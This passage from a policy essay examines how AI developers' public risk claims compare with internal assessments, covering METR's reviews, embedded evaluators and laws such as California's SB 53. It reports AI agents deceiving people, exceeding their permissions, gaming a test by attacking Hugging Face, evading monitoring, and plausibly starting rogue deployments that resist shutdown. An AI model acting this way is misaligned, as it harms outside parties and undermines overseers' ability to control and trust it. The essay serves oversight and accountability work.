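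Anthropic slightly understated the threat by claiming that nobody thought the model met the threshold. It reported weak evidence carelessly, but the gap was probably not material, because one missing answer would not change most readers' conclusions and Anthropic had already disclosed the five original answers and the follow-up in the model's system card.

METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but said the evidence in the report was inadequate to establish it. Based on that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. Its agreement rested largely on its own tests and on the absence of credible reports that the model had automated research in any dangerous field. Anthropic also told METR some reassuring things privately, so the company had a stronger case than the one it published.

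Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any cuts this time, so METR had none to assess. Yet the contents page of Anthropic's full risk report lists one appendix only as redacted. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to correct the survey result in the public report and wrote its updated review on that assumption.

### Four companies at once

On 19 May 2026, METR published its own assessment covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Between mid-February and mid-March, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also supplied private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly AI was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then decided which of their non-public facts METR could include in the public report.

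In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR looked for signs that AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one. They could not have made it robust against a determined effort to shut it down, but METR expected robust rogue deployments to become more plausible within months.

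According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the work or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial tests, METR knew of no agents that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. It found that the companies' monitoring caught many problems but varied in quality.

These conclusions were more alarming than those in METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports, partly because METR had asked a different question. A model may be able to start something small and unauthorised and still be very unlikely to help cause a catastrophe.

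The companies could not veto the public report, but any of them could have silently left the project before approving the use of its information. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR also mentioned redactions only when it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions.

METR was unusually frank about its own restraint. It needed good relationships with the companies, and this affected which redactions it challenged. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. This may have been necessary to get four competitors to take part, but it makes the report hard to use for checking any one of them. Someone looking for a gap between Google's public account and its internal assessment, for example, would need METR's private report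 on Google and the company's public statements from the same months.

### The Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July was an early test of METR's assessment. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes OpenAI's agents as trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. That closely resembles the behaviour METR reported in May, when it said that agents overreached to complete hard tasks. OpenAI had started the agents itself, so this was not quite a rogue deployment, but it had not given them permission to attack another company.

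On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the attack and METR published an independent account. The two accounts agree on who was responsible. OpenAI had already concluded that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. METR thought their main aim was to understand how the test was scored, more than to steal the answers.

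What to do next depends on the agents' motive. If they had been seeking only the answers, OpenAI could have reduced the danger by storing the answers more securely. But agents that break into other systems to learn how they are scored might do so during almost any difficult test.

The agreement between OpenAI and METR would be more convincing if they had worked from separate evidence. The agents ran on OpenAI's systems, so METR must have depended heavily on the company's records. The investigation's title in METR's *Featured Research* also gives its subject as the agents' "behavior, reasoning and collaboration". An account of what the agents did cannot show whether OpenAI's executives had privately expected something like it.

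Better evidence on that question exists, though most of it is not public. By July, OpenAI had received METR's public and private reports, and two OpenAI employees had warned executives about poor monitoring. If the private report described weaknesses that OpenAI publicly denied in June, OpenAI was understating the threat.

A single well-documented incident may also give a misleading picture of a company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing "loss of control" at OpenAI. This is an allegation in a lawsuit, but there is still a selection problem, because Hugging Face could report the attack itself, whereas an incident that harms nobody outside a company may never reach an independent investigator.

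### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Altman matched Amodei's pledge to embed outside evaluators and promised them "employee-like access". More than 100 researchers and other specialists then signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted companies to use several independent evaluators, give them the same access as highly privileged staff, let them publish their findings and the terms of their work, and protect them from retaliation.

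Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, a consulting firm. Accenture already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic was to pay for its work. The signatories of the letter had said that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess.

The arrangement with METR came closer to what they had asked for. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, said the company wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal tools. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

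Anthropic's staff can talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Staff cannot share customer data, details of model architecture or legally privileged information. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted text. Other evaluators have weaker rights; SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish its findings.

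The exclusion for privileged information is reasonable, since companies need confidential legal advice. But the tobacco companies misused the same protection to keep research secret. Anthropic could reduce the risk of similar misuse by giving METR a list of the documents it withholds as privileged, with their dates, authors and general subjects.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR and three other organisations:

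- **Apollo Research** will send six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. It also plans to assess the company's monitoring.
- **Transluce** will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
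- **Goodfire** will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

The access was narrower than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that such work had no standards yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment.

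Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold information for security, technical or intellectual property reasons, but not simply because it is unfavourable.

Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a senior executive privately thinks a model is unsafe, and no document supported this, Apollo could publish the claim only if OpenAI confirmed it. Otherwise, Apollo could say that OpenAI had refused to confirm something. This restriction matters because evidence of a gap between leaders' public and private views is most likely to appear in conversations.

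Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses the organisation's right to explain the limits of its work. This right is valuable because readers who know which questions Apollo could not answer are less likely to mistake its silence for reassurance.

Employees also have to feel safe talking to evaluators. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whichever side is right, an employee who has read about the dismissals may hesitate to give an evaluator an unflattering document.

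The evaluators' power to publish has varied a great deal:

| Arrangement | What the company could stop |
|---|---|
| METR's two Anthropic reviews in spring 2026 | The whole review |
| METR's report on four companies | Use of its non-public facts; it could also withdraw silently |
| METR inside Anthropic | Details in narrow categories agreed in advance |
| Apollo inside OpenAI | Confidential evidence, and staff statements that Apollo cannot independently establish |

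### The limits of access by agreement

The company still chooses who reviews it and what they review. For example, METR did not review the sections on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's February report, so its broadly favourable findings don't show whether those sections were fair. A contract could let the reviewer add questions and publish a list of any that the company refuses. It could also let someone other than management choose the reviewer. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust already had the power to request an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not used it.

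Reviewers also get many of their facts from the company's staff. During the pilot, METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into its newer model. This dependence can make a favourable review weaker evidence. Suppose a reviewer would approve a fair report 95% of the time. If it saw only what the company handed over, it might also approve a misleading report 60% of the time, and its approval would raise an undecided reader's confidence that the report is fair from 50% to 61%. If the reviewer could search the files itself and approved only 20% of misleading reports, its approval would raise that confidence to 83%.

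To get that benefit, a contract should let reviewers draw their own samples from the original records and choose whom to interview from a full staff list. It should also require a named executive to sign the company's answers to the reviewers' questions. An executive who has to sign is more likely to check whether, for instance, the training pressure was negligible.

Reviewers' independence depends on more than money. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but it cannot do them without the companies, which have given it access and free use of their models. A company that dislikes one report can decline to take part in the next. The contract should therefore run for a fixed period, with any funding committed in advance, and the company should have to give public reasons for ending it early. The ban on retaliation should cover employees who speak to the reviewers as well as the reviewers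 themselves. Mandatory audits would give reviewers more independence, because the company could not refuse the next review.

Reviewers have the most difficulty discovering what leaders believe but have not written down. METR compared Anthropic's published reports with unredacted drafts and supporting evidence, so its findings concern the official assessment. It did not set out to compare the reports or the internal material with Amodei's speeches or private opinions. A chief executive could approve a report that calls a risk "very low" and tell a friend that she puts it at 10%, and the report could still pass every review METR has carried out.

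A contract could require the people who approve a risk report to first record their own estimates of the danger, with dates and reasons, and give them to the reviewer in confidence. The reviewer could then interview each person alone and say publicly whether their estimates differed materially from the report or from their public statements. Leaders could still lie, but they would have to do it in writing, and the reviewer could compare their answers with their colleagues'.

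## What the law makes developers disclose

METR could read Anthropic's internal risk assessments only because Anthropic agreed. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to disclose some of their assessments and has banned misleading statements about catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union has its own rules. In September 2026, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

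| Instrument | What officials receive | What the public sees | Maximum penalty for a false statement | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | A safety framework; a report with each new model | $1 million per violation | Attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same | Much the same | $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney general |
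| Illinois's SB 315 | The same, plus a redacted audit | The same, plus a redacted audit | $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney general; annual auditor |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Full frameworks and model reports | Summaries, where needed | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for misleading the Commission | European Commission |
| White House accord | Nothing by law | Whatever companies choose | None | Auditors the companies hire |

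### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies in full to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires them to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

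The public doesn't see the summaries about internal use. They are exempt from California's public records law, according to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, but legislators removed that requirement, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The change matters because developers usually use their most capable models internally before anyone else has access. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, note that Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

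California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The definition doesn't cover a rival's lead, so a developer that exaggerated China's progress to win government money would not break SB 53 by doing so, even if its private plans focused on competition from Google.

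Delaney and colleagues point out that the law also sets no minimum standard for the framework. A developer has to keep the promises it makes there, but it can choose to promise little. If it redacts a published document, it must explain the type of redaction and the reason, as far as it safely can. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years, which at least preserves something for an investigator to compare with the public version.

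Not every alarming event leads to an incident report. California's *Labor Code section 1107*, which defines a "critical safety incident" for whistleblower cases, counts loss of control only if someone is injured or killed. It counts a model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It is debatable whether the attack on Hugging Face would qualify under that definition.

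### When a public statement would break the law

Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it is following its framework. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

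Larkfield, the invented developer, shows how this might work. On 4 March its chief executive said that the company's safeguards blocked requests for help with biological weapons. In tests that had ended in February, testers beat the safeguards in 4 of 10 attempts. To win a case against Larkfield, California's attorney general would probably have to establish four things:

- **Subject:** the statement was about catastrophic risk from Larkfield's own models or Larkfield's management of it.
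- **Falsity:** it was false or misleading when she made it.
- **Materiality:** the difference was important enough to matter to the people relying on it.
- **No excuse:** she did not make it in good faith, or it was unreasonable in the circumstances. Courts often make the party claiming an exception prove it, so Larkfield might have to show the opposite.

The claim about safeguards is a good candidate because it concerns Larkfield's own precautions, and a legislator who knew about the failures would probably want a different bill. The February results would show that the claim was misleading, and an email showing that the chief executive had read them would defeat her defence of good faith.

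Her claim that untrained people could make a weapon within two years would be harder to prosecute. The ban covers exaggeration as well as reassurance, but she was talking about "a model like Larkfield's", which might mean the whole industry. She was also making a forecast, and the attorney general would need to show that it was misleading on 4 March. The memo that put the date at least five years away wasn't finished until 19 March.

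A gap between the public account and the internal assessment is therefore not illegal in itself. The attorney general has to compare the statement with the facts. If Larkfield's specialists privately thought the safeguards were weak but the safeguards were sound, the chief executive could say they worked without saying anything false. The internal assessment is useful mainly as evidence of what the facts were and what the chief executive knew.

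The exception covers a statement only if it is both honest and reasonable. Suppose Larkfield's managers never told her about the February tests. She would have spoken in good faith, but a court might still find it unreasonable to vouch for safeguards without asking how they had performed. The reasonableness requirement gives companies a reason to make sure bad news reaches their leaders, which a ban on deliberate lies alone would not.

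The fines are small. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* applies them only to large developers, lets only the attorney general sue, and caps them at $1 million per violation. Legislators lowered the cap from $10 million in the same late round of changes that added the good-faith exception, according to the Assembly analysis. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, which is more than $1 million every 11 minutes. A developer would probably worry more about the publicity and about what its files would reveal in court.

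Enforcement also depends on someone noticing the false statement. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance. The law relies on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions, much the same sources that any other outsider has.

### New York, and the auditors in Illinois

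New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Delaney and colleagues describe its text as substantially identical to SB 53's, including the duty to report on internal use. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives different thresholds for New York, 100 casualties and $100 million in computing costs. Those figures match the Act as legislators first passed it, so they may predate its amendment. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California.

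Illinois went further when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state AI laws. The law includes the same ban on misleading statements, with a similar good-faith exception, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From January 2028, it also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. California's legislators had considered audits starting in 2030 but dropped them from the final bill.

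The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the enacted text, requires the auditor to check compliance with the whole section on frontier frameworks, including its ban on misleading statements. A thorough auditor would therefore have to compare a developer's public statements about catastrophic risk with its files. METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports did not cover executives' speeches.

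Under the same version, the auditor can see unredacted copies of everything the developer publishes under the Act and other materials reasonably necessary for the audit. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, which might rule out an arrangement like Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic. The developer can pay the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result. The lead auditor has to sign the report, list any material departures from the rules and explain them.

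The developer still chooses the auditor. It can require the auditor to read sensitive files on site, and it can restrict note-taking. The auditor decides whether the developer has "substantially" complied, so a few misleading speeches might not change the result. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report and a summary within 30 days of receiving it. The first report may not be public until well into 2028.

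The White House accord of 29 September 2026, signed by President Trump and six technology executives, also provides for an external auditor, along with internal controls and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. But the accord is voluntary, and nobody could fine a company under it for breaking its promise to hire an auditor. In Illinois, the attorney general could seek up to $1 million for the first missed audit and $3 million for the next. The accord's advantage is that it doesn't depend on state laws the administration opposes.

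### What the European Commission can demand

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A code of practice explains how to do this. Signing it is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

Signatories to the code must send the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, a full safety framework and a report on each model. The code, as quoted by Delaney and colleagues, requires a "detailed justification" of why the model's risks are acceptable. The developer must also describe its security measures and how it uses the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The Act doesn't explicitly state whether it covers purely internal use, though the code defines "use" to include the developer's own use.

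Signatories publish only summaries of these documents, and only when doing so helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. European officials can therefore compare the full documents with the public summaries across several companies.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market. It can fine a developer that answers a formal request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $1.5 billion, 1,500 times California's limit for one violation.

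But this penalty applies to misleading the Commission, not the public. A chief executive would not incur it by telling reporters that a model was harmless while giving the Commission an accurate, frightening report. In California, the statement to reporters would be the likely offence.

### What a sufficient report would contain

American developers have a lot of freedom over what they put in their reports on internal use. A company could send California a single page concluding that the risk is low, and it would be hard to tell whether that conclusion matched its internal assessment. Delaney and colleagues propose a standard that would suit California, New York and the EU.

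They want each report to make a "safety case", a structured argument, supported by evidence, that using the model internally is acceptably safe. It would cover two kinds of threat, a model that misbehaves on its own and an employee who misuses or steals it. For each, the developer would address three questions:

| Question | Evidence about a misbehaving model |
|---|---|
| **Means:** could it cause harm, and hide what it was doing? | The share of engineering tasks it can complete in the company's real code; whether it can tell when it is being tested |
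| **Motive:** would it try? | Its behaviour when it appears to be unmonitored; real incidents, including minor ones |
| **Opportunity:** could it succeed undetected? | Its permissions; which activities the company monitors; how often testers get past the controls |

Delaney and colleagues expect arguments about means to weaken first as models become more capable, so successive reports could reveal a change in the internal assessment. Suppose Larkfield's January report argues that its model is incapable of sabotage, and its July report argues that monitoring would catch any attempt. Larkfield is no longer relying on the model being too weak to commit sabotage. If its chief executive still tells legislators in August that the model couldn't do any damage, officials who have read both reports will know to question her.

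Some of the proposed rules would also make it harder for developers to leave out awkward material. A developer would have to present the strongest arguments against its own conclusion, state its uncertainty, and explain why any listed type of evidence was missing. Delaney and colleagues note that without that explanation, readers can't distinguish a deliberate omission from a gap in the assessment. A technical annex would contain the prompts and scoring rules so that others could repeat the tests.

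They also ask developers to report whether training has made a model's written reasoning less reliable for monitoring, the problem METR's questions raised at Anthropic. They cite at least two separate incidents in which Anthropic accidentally trained against its models' chains of thought. They want reports that rely on employee surveys to consider how the company worded the questions and chose the respondents, because both affect how much a survey of 16 people can show.

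A developer would report whenever it started using a substantially more capable or riskier system. If new evidence undermined the previous safety case, the developer would have 14 days to send an update. Quarterly reports would cover small changes that add up over time.

The proposal has limits as a test of public statements. It covers only marginal risk, meaning the risk that internal use adds to the risk from publicly available tools, so a developer could meet the standard while believing that the total risk was high. Evidence about rogue employees would go into a confidential annex because publishing it could help future rogue employees. The standard is also only a recommendation, and it goes beyond what any of the laws require.

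### Who may report a false statement

An employee might tell officials what a developer's thin summary omits. Under California's whistleblower law, reproduced by FindLaw, a developer may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law also protects reports of any violation of SB 53. An employee who reasonably believes that a public statement about safeguards is misleading could therefore take the test results to the attorney general.

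An employee who is fired after making a report and sues must first show that the report probably contributed to the firing. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have fired her anyway. A court can also order temporary protection while the case continues, and must consider whether her treatment would deter other employees from speaking up.

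The law's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who finds a damning memo has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations but not of dangers that break no law. Late amendments to the bill removed protection for contractors, although outside testers may know more about a model's failures than most staff.

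Reporters and outside evaluators aren't on the list of protected recipients either. Balesni and Korbak, the former OpenAI employees who believed they were fired for communicating with evaluators, could not rely on this section for those conversations alone unless the evaluators counted as listed authorities.

Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, update the employee who made a report monthly on the investigation, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any who are accused. This creates useful evidence of what officers and directors were told and when, so it would be difficult for someone who received a report to claim later that they hadn't been told.

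The engrossed Illinois bill contains similar protections and adds the state's emergency agency to the list of recipients. In the EU, general whistleblower rules cover breaches of the AI Act. In Congress, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would cover contractors as well as employees nationwide, and let them complain to the Department of Labor and later sue. This would particularly help workers in states without their own law.

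### How investigators get the documents

A tip alone rarely proves what executives knew, so investigators need the power to demand files. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can issue a civil investigative demand, an order to produce documents, answer written questions or testify. If a company refuses, the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce the order.

On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was conducting an industry-wide inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. An inquiry is not a finding that anyone broke the law. The FTC's general ban on deceptive business practices could apply when a developer's public account of a threat differs from its private one. A company can violate the ban through a claim or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to them.

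The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, which makes its task easier than California's, where good faith can be part of a defence. It does have to connect the statement to consumers, which is simpler for an advertisement that calls a product safe than for testimony about extinction. It usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can seek an order and then penalties if the company breaks the order. Even a voluntary promise can have legal consequences, because a company that advertised its compliance with the White House accord while ignoring it might be committing deception.

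A well-designed demand would ask for more than the final documents. In OpenAI's case, an investigator could request the employees' warnings about poor monitoring, the executives' replies, every draft of public statements about monitoring from the same months, and lists of who received each document. SB 53's five-year retention rule covers information cut from published documents, but not drafts or messages in general, so investigators have to request those before a company deletes them as a matter of routine.

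The public may never see what investigators collect. The FTC generally keeps this material confidential unless it brings a case, and a settlement can end the matter with few documents released. The tobacco settlements required companies to put their files online, and an attorney general who settles with an AI developer could require the same, with dangerous technical details removed.

### What stays hidden

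In California, developers send their internal-use summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, but the attorney general brings the cases over false statements. If a developer writes in a summary that its model often evades monitoring while telling reporters that the monitoring works, nothing will happen unless an emergency official notices the contradiction and tells the attorney general. The engrossed Illinois bill lets both offices handle such reports, but only staff with a specific need can read them.

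The public will start getting some information in January 2027. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the attorney general to report annually on the whistleblower reports his office has reviewed, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists an annual report on safety incidents. Because the whistleblower figures will be anonymous and combined, they may show that employees are raising more concerns, but not which company's public statements those concerns contradict.

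A summary can also conceal disagreement from the officials who read it. Suppose seven of Larkfield's ten specialists put the annual chance of a serious loss of control at 1%, and the other three put it at 20%. Larkfield could accurately write that most of its specialists consider the risk low, even though their estimates average 6.7%. An official who knew about the three higher estimates would ask what they were based on. SB 53 requires only a summary of the assessment, and doesn't explicitly require a developer to mention dissent.

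Fear of liability may also make companies say less. In a discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a contributor argued that the ban on misleading statements gives developers a reason to say nothing about catastrophic risk. Securities law has roughly the opposite effect on a prospectus, because leaving out a risk can lead to a lawsuit. An executive might therefore sound most worried in a document for shareholders and not mention the risk in an interview.

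The effect on private records could be worse. If the memo of 19 March can be used against Larkfield, its lawyers may tell the head of risk to deliver his next warning by phone. The company would know just as much, but the attorney general would have trouble proving it, and the next head of risk might never hear about the failed tests. This danger is plausible, but nobody has measured it. Altman was already keeping sensitive subjects out of email in 2018, long before SB 53, so a thin record today wouldn't by itself show that the law was the cause.

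Companies also have legal reasons to keep written records. A large developer must publish its assessment results and follow its own framework, which is difficult without records. If a public statement turns out to be wrong, the best evidence that it was reasonable is a dated assessment showing which tests the company ran, who objected, and why the decision-makers disagreed.
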